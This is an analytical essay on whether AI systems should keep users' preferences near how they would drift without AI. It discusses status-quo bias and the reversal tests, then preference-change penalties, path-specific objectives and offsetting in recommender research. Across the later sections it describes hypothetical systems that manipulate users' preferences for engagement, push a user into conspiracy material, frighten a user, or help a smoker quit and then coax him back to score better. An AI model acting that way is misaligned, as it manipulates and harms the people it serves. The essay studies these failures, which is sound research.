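A defender can answer that priority for unassisted drift is only a default, and that any sensible reviewer would approve of Ruth's chatbot. That is probably true, but the drift would not be a reason to approve it. The reason would have to be that study is good for her, that she wants it now, or that she would have given it up under pressure. Kanwal and Tran allow for such cases by making an exception where a person's existing course involves structural harm.

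### Who decides which wants are defective

The main objection to such exceptions is that they let a developer decide which wants are defective. If a company may disregard what Ruth would have come to want because her circumstances shaped it, it could give the same reason for disregarding a mother who is glad that she left school, or voters whose opinions its staff dislike. Almost everyone's options are limited in some way, so a company could almost always give this reason. It can also profit from doing so. A company that sells online courses, for example, has an interest in concluding that many people would have wanted to study if their circumstances had been better.

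This is a serious objection, but it has little force against what Ruth's chatbot did. It answered her questions, and nobody at the company had to decide that resignation would have been a mistake. The objection has more force in the case of Clara, who has already given up the idea of college and asks the chatbot only for help with the household budget. If it keeps steering the conversation back to nursing courses, somebody has decided for her that her present wants are defective. Following Khader, the chatbot might ask Clara once whether she would like to hear about evening classes, and drop the subject if she says no. A real offer would also apply Elster's test, since it would let her show whether her lack of interest depended on having no way to attend.

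That leaves the developer some power, because somebody still chooses what the chatbot raises without being asked. But keeping Ruth near her unassisted path leaves power over her wants with her family, her neighbours and whoever sets the price of college. A defender may reasonably prefer that many separate families have this power rather than one company that talks to millions of people. The case for that preference is weaker in places where most families push their daughters the same way.

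Developers also needn't rely entirely on their own opinions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to education, so a company that leaves Ruth's ambition alone isn't imposing its own idea of a good life. But public standards conflict. The Taliban barred women from Afghanistan's universities in December 2022, and a developer whose chatbot has users there must either follow that government's standard or reject it.

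A developer who gives users whatever they prefer may still be making such judgments. According to Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, the dominant justification for recommender systems is that they estimate people's preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. They call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they sketch a research programme that might provide a better foundation. If they are right, giving people what they seem to prefer relies on a weak theory of what is good for them.

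Part of the problem is how researchers test these systems. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that the dominant method relies on measures such as click-through rates, which treat what users do as the truth about what satisfies them. It also cites work arguing that algorithmic systems change the things they are supposed to measure. This is Galbraith's circle, in which a system produces a want and is then credited with satisfying it.

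Unassisted drift has an advantage here, because asking what a person would have wanted without the system avoids judging the system by wants it produced. But Khosrowi and Beck's question about welfare applies to this drift too. Without the chatbot, Ruth at twenty-one would have clicked on recipes and childcare advice and ignored the nursing courses. A designer could predict every click correctly and still know only what she chose from the options she thought she had.

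## Whether the priority is status-quo bias

A designer might accept Ruth's giving up nursing only because it would have happened anyway. Status-quo bias means favouring a state only because it is the existing or default one. If the priority for preference change that would happen without AI has no other basis, designers have no reason to follow it.

### How strongly people favour the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, they chose whether to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version in which the great-uncle left a sum of money. Others read that he had already invested a significant part of it in one of the four, and that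 moving it would cost almost nothing. The risks and returns were the same in every version.

Of the students who read the neutral version, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% when the money was already in those bonds and 21% when it was in something else. These groups were small, and for the other three investments the differences could have been due to chance. But the same pattern appeared in most of the questionnaire. From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if a quarter of people would pick an option from four under neutral wording, 38.5% would pick it when it is the status quo and 20.5% when one of the other options is.

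In another question, 188 students acted as a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. Depending on the version, they read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. The students' allocations to the town averaged 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. They gave the town more when the previous commissioner had given it more, but their averages differed by much less than the earlier allocations did.

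The students were not paid for their answers, and some may have reasoned sensibly, since a previous commissioner's figure is some evidence, though weak, of what works. Still, the finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the original scenarios in preregistered studies with 311 and 316 American participants, and found strong support for the bias in three.

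### Doing nothing, and what is natural

Two other habits of thought, omission bias and the belief that whatever is natural is good, lead to similar judgments. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful outcome that results from doing nothing to a less harmful one that results from acting. A parent shows it if she refuses a vaccine that harms one child in a million because she couldn't bear to have caused the harm herself, even though the disease it prevents harms ten in a million.

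Status-quo bias differs from omission bias and from trust in the natural. Suppose Maya has used her news app for a year, and on Monday a new recommender will replace the old one unless somebody at the company cancels the update. A manager with status-quo bias cancels it. A manager with omission bias lets the update go ahead, because then he has done nothing. A manager who trusts the natural wants to switch off both recommenders.

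Giving priority to preference change that would happen without AI resembles omission bias more than status-quo bias, because the baseline in the 2024 definition by Carroll and colleagues is what happens when the system does nothing. This resemblance doesn't prove that anyone is biased, since people can have good reasons for treating acts and omissions differently. One proposed reason is that developers are responsible only for what they change.

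John Stuart Mill argued against the belief that what is natural is good in his essay "Nature", published in 1874, after his death. In one sense of the word, nature is everything that exists and happens, including whatever people do, so advice to follow nature is empty because nobody can do anything else. In a second sense, nature is whatever happens without deliberate human action. Mill argued that following nature in this sense is irrational, because every useful action alters the natural course of things. He also argued that it is immoral, because storms, famine and disease regularly kill people in ways that a person would be hanged for.

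Neither meaning of "natural" supports giving priority to unassisted drift. In the first sense, a taste that Maya's app produced is as natural as any other. In the second, her unassisted drift is hardly natural, since advertisers, broadcasters and a vegetarian friend all deliberately influence it. Bostrom and Ord (2006) speculate in *The Reversal Test* that the popular preference for the natural may come partly from status-quo bias.

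### A path instead of a state

A designer who favours the way Maya's tastes would drift without AI protects a default process, wherever it leads, whereas one who favours her January tastes protects a fixed state. The first designer can truthfully say that he welcomes change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments provide little evidence about him, because their students chose among fixed options, such as keeping an inherited portfolio.

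He could still be biased. Bostrom and Ord point out that the status quo can mean either the present value of something or whatever will result if nobody intervenes. Preserving the status quo requires different actions under the two readings whenever things are changing by themselves. If Maya's interest in sensational news is 0.60 in June and rising, holding it at 0.60 preserves the status quo on the first reading, while letting it rise preserves it on the second.

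### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised their test for disputes about enhancing human intelligence. Many people think that raising intelligence would make the world worse, but few of them think that lowering it would make the world better, which implies that the present level happens to be the best one. In its general form, the test runs:

1. Someone thinks that changing a parameter (anything that can take higher or lower values) would have bad consequences overall.
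2. Consider a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that this would also have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect them of status-quo bias.

A local optimum is a value of a parameter from which a small move either way makes things worse. The test relies on such values being rare, which would make it a coincidence if the present value were one.

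In the earlier example of the three baselines, Maya's interest in sensational news would have reached 0.70 by December with no recommender. A defender of unassisted drift might say that an app that raised it to 0.78 would be bad for her. To apply the test, we then ask him about an app that lowered it to 0.62. If he says that this would also leave her worse off, he needs to explain why 0.70 is better for her than slightly more or slightly less.

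The explanation is harder to give for a path than for a state. Maya's unassisted interest rises through the year, so the best level for her would have to match it every month. The best level would also have to depend on what broadcasters decide. If one of them had cancelled a crime series, her interest might have risen to only 0.66, and the defender would have to say that 0.66 was best for her.

Such a match needn't be a coincidence if the same process moves both her tastes and what is good for her. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of explanation for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because evolution would have weeded out worse ratios. Likewise, if Maya's tastes change because she tries things and keeps what she finds worthwhile, they should roughly follow what is good for her. That is believable for the meals she cooks with her friend, but much less so for sensational news,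 because broadcasters keep the programmes that hold an audience. Bostrom and Ord similarly point out that evolution selects for having descendants, not for happiness.

Many defenders would instead say that 0.62 would be better for Maya but that the app has no right to bring it about. This answer passes the test, because the test covers only claims about consequences. But defenders who give it can no longer claim that the unassisted amount is the best amount.

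Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof. The test is also hard to apply to some preference changes because they aren't small steps up or down a single scale. Giving up meat, for example, would change Maya's cooking, friendships and conscience at once. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test's result becomes less definite as the change gets larger.

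### When a television channel closes and reopens

Their second test deals with people who have an answer to the first one. In the story that introduces it, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and using it seems plainly right. Years later the chemical is about to vanish, and everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. Nobody would pour in more poison to prevent this. The general version, the double reversal test, runs:

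1. Someone thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall.
2. Imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter one way. Would it be good to intervene to cancel out the change and preserve the status quo?
3. If so, imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to disappear. Would it be good to undo the intervention?
4. If not, there is a strong case, unless somebody can rebut it, that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor.

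Suppose Maya is again heading for 0.70, and then a local television channel closes whose calm evening news she watches. Without it she is heading for 0.78. Her AI assistant mentions the town's newspaper, she subscribes, and she is back on course for 0.70. Some months later the channel reopens, and with both the channel and the newspaper she is heading for 0.62.

To restore the old path, the assistant would have to talk Maya out of her subscription, and hardly anyone would want that. But a defender of the priority who welcomed the suggestion when the channel closed, and who wouldn't undo it now, has accepted that 0.62 is no worse for her than 0.70. It follows, in the fourth step, that there was a good case for mentioning the newspaper even if the channel had never closed.

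He might insist that the assistant should undo its work, and people sometimes have good reasons for this answer. In Bostrom and Ord's example, doors, clothes and vehicles suit people of the current average height, so it could make sense to use growth hormone to counter a fall in height and to stop when the cause disappeared. But nothing in Maya's life is built to fit an interest of 0.70 in sensational news.

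A better answer is that the assistant should not have tried to restore the old path. The closure would have happened without the assistant, so it changed the unassisted path, and the course to 0.78 became the one to respect. The defender then stops at the second step, so the test doesn't show that he has status-quo bias. This is the consistent way to give priority to unassisted drift, and it shows that he isn't attached to any particular level. But he has to accept every turn the path takes. Even if the company that makes the assistant had bought the channel and closed it, the path without the assistant would still include the closure, and Maya's move to 0.78 would count as unassisted.

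### The costs and risks of changing

Defenders can also look for a good reason to stay with the default. That reason must still hold when the default is changing and when, as the research on brands and feeds suggests, whoever controls what is prominent partly engineers the change.

Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a legitimate reason for keeping things as they are. The United States might be better off with metric units, for example, but switching would be expensive. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) considers a case without such costs. A genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right, with every sign reversed and every driver remembering the new rule. Nebel observes that many people would see no reason to keep to the left merely because that is the current practice.

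Transition costs favour keeping Maya's current tastes over following the path they would take without the app. If her tastes would change a good deal on that path, following it means giving up habits and learning new ones, and an app that held her near her January tastes would save her the trouble. However, she can also lose something when her tastes differ from other people's, and this does favour the path. If everybody at work starts watching the same series and Maya's app steers her elsewhere, she loses something to talk about at lunch, even if a marketing campaign made the series popular. This reply therefore holds even when marketers engineered the change, but it applies only to tastes that people share, and missing some lunchtime conversation is a small loss compared with an addiction or a false belief.

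The reply from risk starts from the premise that designers don't know which changes are good. Ignorance alone favours neither side, as Bostrom and Ord stress, because an unfamiliar change may also turn out better than expected. The choice depends on how large the possible gains and losses are. Suppose that a new recommender has an 80% chance of making users' lives better by one unit and a 20% chance of making them worse by ten. The expected result is a loss of 1.2 units, so caution is right. If the possible loss is only three units, the expected result is a gain of 0.2 units.

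Defenders therefore need to show that an AI system could do much more harm than good compared with the drift. Their case depends on the drift being familiar, and the drift becomes less familiar as it speeds up or as new technology shapes it. If Maya's preferences, without the AI, would now be shaped by rival feeds and automated advertising that nobody had seen ten years ago, leaving her to them is also an experiment. The argument from risk holds for the slow and familiar parts of the drift, such as how tastes change with age.

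*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) is more sympathetic to the bias, suggesting that an inborn inclination of this sort probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be right, but an inherited wariness of change would make Maya as wary of an unfamiliar drift in her preferences as of unfamiliar software.

### Keeping what is already valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. This conservatism is not a right-wing political position. He argues that a person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. She can also value it because of its special relation to her. Cohen adds briefly that people must accept some things as given. The bias is not absolute, as a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*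 in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

Nebel applies this idea to the reversal test. He illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which Job loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to regret the exchange. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth having. Nebel calls this a partial rescue because the reasons for enhancement may still be stronger. He defines status-quo bias as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo, though not necessarily for that reason alone, and concludes that the disposition is sometimes fully rational.

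Cohen's principle is the best defence of attachment to the status quo, but it supports keeping valuable things that already exist, not letting them change as they would without AI. Suppose that Maya and her friend cook together every Sunday, and that without AI the habit would give way to delivered meals. The principle gives Maya a reason to keep the Sundays, and would even support an assistant that helped to keep them going. Danaher argues along these lines in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* that preserving our present values may require enhancing human beings. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), also find no sweeping objection to enhancement in Cohen's view.

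The principle also stops applying to the unassisted path once Maya starts using the app. Nebel reads it as covering what will actually exist as well as what exists now. Before she installs the app, her unassisted future might qualify. Afterwards, that future never happens, and the app has helped create some of the valuable things in her life. If the app introduced her to documentaries about farming that she has come to love, Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep that love, although she would never have acquired it unaided.

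Neither philosopher thinks we should protect everything that exists. Nebel says that conservatism gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and warns that people may use it to rationalise favouring the status quo too often. So conservatism would not protect Ruth's resignation if it came from an unjust lack of options, whereas priority for unassisted drift would.

Cohen's remark about accepting the given looks more promising, because it concerns an attitude to change and not only the value of existing things. He thought that "universal mastery over everything" was a repugnant aim. A designer who agreed would not try to optimise all of Maya's tastes. But much of her drift isn't given, since the delivery company and the broadcasters were already trying to master her tastes. The remark therefore supports priority only for changes that nobody planned, such as tiring of a favourite song. For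 other changes, it is as much a reason for modesty in advertisers as in designers.

Nebel also makes a more tentative argument, based on the philosopher Larry Temkin's reasons to think that A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Nobody could then rank the options simply by comparing them with one another. Nebel suggests comparing each with a fixed reference point instead, and proposes the status quo because it is the situation the person deciding is in. A committee filling a vacant post, for example, could choose the applicant who improves most on leaving the post empty. This supports using some reference point, but Maya's status quo in June is her actual situation, including the app, not the course she would have followed without it.

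### A right not to be steered

The reversal tests don't address an objection to the steering itself. Bostrom and Ord say they consider only consequences, and they leave open the possibility that some acts are wrong whatever the results. A defender can therefore grant that Maya would be better off at 0.62 and still hold that the app must not push her there, because her tastes are up to her.

Bostrom and Ord would let critics check this view for bias by changing the parameter from Maya's interest in sensational news to companies' control over people's tastes. Someone who thinks more control would be bad then has to say whether less would be good. Bostrom and Ord think Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children, may pass such a test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they do now. A defender passes in the same way if he also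 wants advertisers to have less influence over Maya. If he objects only to the app's influence, he needs to explain why advertisers already have the right amount.

A right of this kind can't forbid every effect on a person's preferences, so it makes more sense as a right against influence that bypasses her judgment. That right doesn't depend on her preferences staying fixed by default. It also still holds if other people deliberately shape how her preferences would change without AI, and it applies to them too.

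For the same reason, it protects Maya rather than the drift in her preferences. When the channel closed, it allowed the assistant to mention the newspaper openly and let her decide. When the channel reopened, it forbade any covert attempt to make her cancel. Maya can also waive it. If she asks the assistant to help her read less sensational news, she has permitted the steering, but a rule that keeps her near her unassisted path would still count the assistant's success as a departure.

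## Systems trained to keep people near their unassisted path

A rule about unassisted drift affects a system's behaviour only if it is part of the score the system learns to raise. Researchers have included such a rule in several ways. Some deduct points when a person moves away from the path she would have followed without the system, and others score the system as though she had stayed on that path. A more recent proposal allows a change only if every version of the person would accept it. The results come from papers published in 2022 and 2024, and all use simulated users or small invented examples.

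### Three versions of the same user

The 2022 recommender by Carroll and colleagues builds on their distance formula, which compares what an item x is worth to a person's current preferences, u, with what it would be worth to her on a baseline path. The researchers use two baselines at once: her starting preferences, u₀, and her preferences under a random feed, v. The recommender then learns to maximise this score:

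Σ E[ x·u + ν₁ (x·u₀) + ν₂ (x·v) ]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set how much each baseline counts. The formula comes from subtracting the two distances from ordinary engagement. If a designer takes off a fraction w of each distance, the score for one item is

x·u − w (x·u − x·u₀) − w (x·u − x·v) = (1 − 2w) x·u + w (x·u₀) + w (x·v)

Carroll and colleagues set w to one third in their experiments, which gives the three terms equal weight. In effect, three versions of the same user rate every item.

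Suppose an angry column is worth 0.9 by Maya's current tastes, 0.1 by her January tastes and 0.4 by the tastes she would have developed on a random feed. A local news story is worth 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. A recommender scored only on engagement shows her the column. The penalised recommender shows her the local story, because its three values add up to 1.9, against 1.4 for the column. Over a year, it also scores higher by keeping the three sets of tastes from diverging, because an item can score well on all three only if they are similar.

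Nobody can observe a preference directly, let alone one that a person would have had under a different feed, so the method estimates both:

1. Collect records of the items each user saw and the ones she picked.
2. Train a model to estimate her preferences from these records, and check it by how well it predicts her next pick.
3. Use the model to simulate how her preferences would change under a new recommender and under a random feed.
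4. Train the new recommender on these simulated users with the three-part score.

The second step assumes that designers know how preferences turn into choices. When the researchers deliberately gave the model a wrong assumption about this, its estimates were about as good as before. A worse assumption also made the model worse at predicting choices, which would help designers notice the mistake with real users.

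### What the penalty did

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could not check its estimates against the truth with real ones. They made some preferences more engaging than others, so a recommender that planned ahead would gain by changing users' preferences. They warn that not every real setting works this way.

Some recommenders were trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards a system for its total score over many steps. Others were myopic, optimizing only the next pick. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. Its middle columns show how each version of the user would rate the same picks. Because of rounding, the parts don't quite add up to the sums.

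| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement, 7.49, by making users' preferences easier to satisfy. The items it led them to choose had no value under their initial preferences and negative value under the preferences they would have developed on a random feed. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, but the sum of engagement and these two values rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

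The loss of engagement is about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but it would matter to a company that sells adverts by the click. Some companies would not accept it without a law, or at least a good deal of public pressure.

The jump in the sum doesn't show that users were better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Its high score shows only that the training worked. The researchers regard the sum as a better stand-in for true value than engagement alone, but the experiment can't test this belief because nothing in the simulation specifies which preferences are good for users. They also plotted where users ended up, and the penalised recommender kept them closer to the two baselines, but the sum already measures that closeness.

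The penalty also combines two ideas of leaving someone alone. The starting-preference term resists all change, while the random-feed term allows some. The penalised recommender's picks suited users' starting preferences (6.21) better than their current preferences (5.28) or their random-feed preferences (4.57). To allow for unassisted drift, a designer would have to lower the weight on starting preferences, and the equal-weight results don't show what would happen then.

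Estimation errors cause a further problem. In a more realistic version of the experiment, the recommenders trained on the model's imitation of the simulated users instead of the users themselves. The true sums were then 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. A real designer would see only the model's estimates, which were 7.17 and 15.15. These rank the two recommenders correctly, as Carroll and colleagues stress, so someone choosing between them would choose well. But the estimate for the unpenalised recommender is more than double the true sum. On the random-feed preferences alone, the model scored that recommender's picks at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A regulator who approved any system with a positive score on those preferences would have wrongly approved the unpenalised recommender.

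### Removing the motive

The penalised recommender is still rewarded for current engagement, so it can still increase its reward by changing its users. The penalty only outweighs that gain, whereas Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the gain itself.

Showing Maya an article can earn clicks directly, because she likes the article. It can also earn clicks through her preferences, because reading it changes what she will click on later. A path-specific objective counts the direct effect and ignores the effect that runs through her preferences. Write a for the action the system is considering, ā for a default action, and Z for her preferences, with Z_a meaning the preferences that would follow from action a. Ordinary training scores the action by U(a, Z_a), the total reward when her preferences respond to what the system does. The path-specific objective scores it by

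U(a, Z_ā)

which is the reward the same action would earn if her preferences had followed the default course. Whatever the app does to Maya's tastes in reality, the calculation leaves the change out, so there is no reward for causing it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the reward is calculated as if the person were still blocking the path, so the short way earns nothing and the agent takes the long way.

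The agent won't push anyone into the river, but if the person falls in for some other reason, or because the agent blundered, it will take the short way. The researchers think this is often what designers would want, since a system should respond to the world as it finds it. The result is less comfortable with preferences. An app trained this way would have no incentive to make Maya fond of conspiracy theories, but if it did so by accident, it would also have no incentive to stop supplying them.

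In their experiment with simulated recommenders, users who clicked came back more often, and every ten steps the researchers replaced the worst-scoring systems with copies of the best. Under ordinary scoring, this unintentionally rewarded systems that had encouraged predictable users to come back and become even more predictable. The researchers then used the path-specific objective to decide which systems to copy.

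Preferences drifted less as a result, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. Results were similar whether the default course came from a trusted policy, an assumed rule or freezing the preferences, though the trusted policy did marginally better. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Users' loyalty grew as it had before. The researchers wanted this, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

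But the drift did not stop. The simulated users grow fonder of topics they see repeatedly, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same ones, so it changes their preferences even when nothing rewards the change. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an older method that moves each system to new users at every step. This slowed the drift at first but produced more of it in the end, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

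Measuring a path-specific effect is harder in the real world than in a simulation. An experimenter would have to see Maya read the article while her preferences developed as though she had not. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot identify such effects without further assumptions. A company using this method would therefore depend on a simulator of its users, as Carroll and colleagues do, and the simulator's errors would affect its measurements.

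### Bob and Derek under four objectives

A designer who rejects engagement alone as the objective still has to decide whose preferences to use in evaluating the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers in their 2024 paper, and two of their toy examples show why none of the obvious ones works in every case.

Bob dislikes conspiracy material until he sees some. At first he rates being left alone at +10 and being shown the material at −100. Once converted, he rates the material at +100 and being left alone at −100. Any step without the material returns him to his original state. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one.

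The real-time objective rates each step by the person's preferences at that moment. Over ten steps, showing Bob the material every time scores −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. Leaving him alone scores 100, so the system converts him. The initial objective rates every step by his preferences at the start, so ten exposures score −1,000 and the system leaves him alone. The natural-shifts objective, which uses his unassisted preferences, gives the same result, because he would not have changed on his own.

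The results are reversed for Derek. Under the real-time objective, Derek rates each step at −10 once he has become a poet, so the system scores higher if it never encourages him. Under the initial and natural-shifts objectives, the ambitious Derek rates every step, so the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The constrained objective uses real-time ratings but forbids any influence on the person.

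| Objective | Whose preferences rate each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Keep showing him the material | Leave him alone |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural-shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained | The person's at that moment, on an unaltered path | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

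Real-time ratings fail in Bob's case because the system changes his preferences, and those changed preferences lead him to approve of the change. Ratings based on his initial or unassisted preferences avoid this problem, so his unassisted preferences are a safer standard than his converted ones. In Derek's case, such ratings miss how the system's help is affecting him, so his current preferences are a better standard than his unassisted ones.

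The paper shows another fault of real-time ratings with an example. Suppose a person rates being left alone at 5 and being changed at 0. After the change, he rates being left alone at 25 and being kept in his changed state at 20. Leaving him alone for ten steps would earn 50 points. Changing him at the first step, keeping him changed for the next eight and leaving him alone at the last would earn 185. The system therefore scores higher by turning him into someone who gives higher ratings, even though he would rather be left alone both before and after the change. Adding the ratings together assumes that a point from one version of a person is worth as much as a point from another.

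The constrained objective leaves both Bob and Derek alone, which seems right, but it does so by ruling out nearly everything. It is especially restrictive for an adviser, because changing someone's beliefs also counts as influence. A chatbot could still tell Maya what she already knows, but telling her something she would not otherwise have learned would usually put her on a different path.

### Letting every version of the person object

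Carroll and colleagues propose an objective, ParetoUD, that doesn't try to prevent influence. It considers only policies that meet their rule of unambiguous desirability, under which every version of the person must rate the system's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other is rated at least as highly by every version of the person and more highly by at least one.

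This objective can permit a substantial change in preferences. In the researchers' example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can talk Taylor into either. The stuck Taylor would be happy with either career, the cook would rather be a cook, and the teacher would rather be a teacher, but all three versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst. The objective therefore allows the system to encourage either career, even though this changes what Taylor wants. It doesn't determine which career to encourage, and the researchers suggest choosing arbitrarily. In practice somebody would make that choice, and a company that trains teachers would have a reason to favor teaching.

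ParetoUD compares every policy with inaction, so the unassisted path becomes a minimum standard instead of a target. The system may influence people in any way that every version of them prefers to being left alone. It still leaves Bob and Derek alone, because in each case a version of the man would rate its influence below inaction.

Giving every version a veto can block help, as it did for Ruth, but it can also fail to protect someone. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI could get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of him prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so frightening him passes the test. But he rates his situation at −5 when frightened and at −1 when not. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as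 hard to assess. The test covers only each version's preferences between outcomes, not whether he wanted to become the anxious version. They acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about which preferences to have, and they suggest adding a way to do so.

### What the restrictions cost

Each of these safeguards also blocks help. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she will be tired and refuse them. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same numbers as Bob's, so the natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives all leave her on the couch.

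These objectives favor letting a tired woman stay on the couch when she refuses her trainer's nudges, because she would have stayed there without the trainer. Some people will think this result is right because she said no, even if she was tired, but her refusal isn't why the objectives favor it. The evening could score the same if she had signed up for the nudges that morning and asked the trainer to ignore her later complaints.

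The 2022 penalty has a similar drawback. If Maya's angry column were replaced with an article on astronomy, a subject she discovered through the app and now loves, and the three ratings stayed the same, the penalised recommender would drop astronomy and show her the local news. A designer could reduce the weights on the two baselines. If the weights are equal, the recommender would show astronomy once each falls below 0.375, but at those weights it would also show the angry column in the original example. The weights control how far the app may take Maya from the baselines, but they don't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

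This drawback is acceptable for some products. Few people open a video app to change themselves, so an app that left their tastes roughly unchanged would still do most of what they want from it. But a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to change people, so its designers would have to specify which changes are welcome, a judgment the penalty was supposed to spare them.

### Undoing a good change

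A system trained to stay near the unassisted path can help someone and then undo that help, which is worse than not helping.

The problem first appeared in the research on side effects that Carroll and colleagues drew on for their penalty. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2019) describes a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and smash. A robot earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, but loses points for any difference between the world as it is and as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The vase would have smashed without the robot, so after collecting its reward, the robot can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

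The same can happen with a person. Suppose Omar asks an app to help him stop smoking, and without it he would still be smoking in December. The app earns 20 points when he stops at the end of March. From April on, it loses 0.1 points for every day he doesn't want a cigarette, because on his unassisted path he would want one. If it leaves him alone after he stops, it loses 27.5 points over the 275 days to the end of the year, and its total score is −7.5. If it never helps him, the total is 0. If it helps him stop and then coaxes him back to smoking after ten days, the total is 19, so the app scores best by helping him quit and then getting him to smoke again.

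Nobody would design an app to undo a good change in its user, and a designer who noticed this happening would add a rule against it. It would be easy to notice in an app sold as a way to quit a habit, but a feed that gradually brings a user back to what she used to read would look like ordinary personalisation. The problem could not have shown up in the 2022 simulation, which did not label any change in its simulated users as good.

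Offsetting is sometimes desirable. If an app has pushed Maya towards conspiracy theories by mistake, its designers would want it to steer her back, and a penalty measured from her original unassisted path trains it to do so. But the same penalty also trains a system to undo its benefits, because it counts any departure from that path, good or bad.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by changing the baseline. They compare each of the robot's actions with doing nothing from that moment on, instead of with having done nothing since the beginning. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back incurs a penalty. Likewise, once Omar has stopped smoking, the baseline is that he continues not to smoke, and the app would be penalized for coaxing him to start again.

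The drawback is that the system's past effects become part of the baseline. Suppose Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist and the system uses the natural-shifts objective. If it plans ten steps from that point and keeps to the plan, it shows him conspiracy material once, because the objective evaluates the first step by his current preferences. It then stops, because without the system he would have returned to his original preferences after one step, and the objective evaluates the other nine steps by those.

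Now suppose that the system replans at every step. Each new plan starts with Bob still converted by the last exposure and uses his converted preferences to evaluate the next step. So the system shows him the material at every step, each time planning to stop afterwards, although he would recover if it did nothing for a single step. Carroll and colleagues report this result in a table of policies for systems that replan.

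Path-specific objectives also restart from the person's current state, so they avoid offsetting but don't account for past influence. If a designer keeps the original baseline, the system may undo its own good effects. Updating the baseline avoids this, but the system may then never correct harm it has caused. It might be safer to keep both baselines and have a human review cases where they give different results, though someone would still have to decide whether Omar's change was good.

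### Testing the rules on real people

The simulations and toy examples show that researchers can write these rules down and train systems on them, and how the rules can fail. They can't show how much a penalty would change what real users want, or how much engagement a real platform would lose. It is uncertain whether anyone has since tested such a penalty on real users or on a language-model assistant, because a company could run a trial without publishing it.

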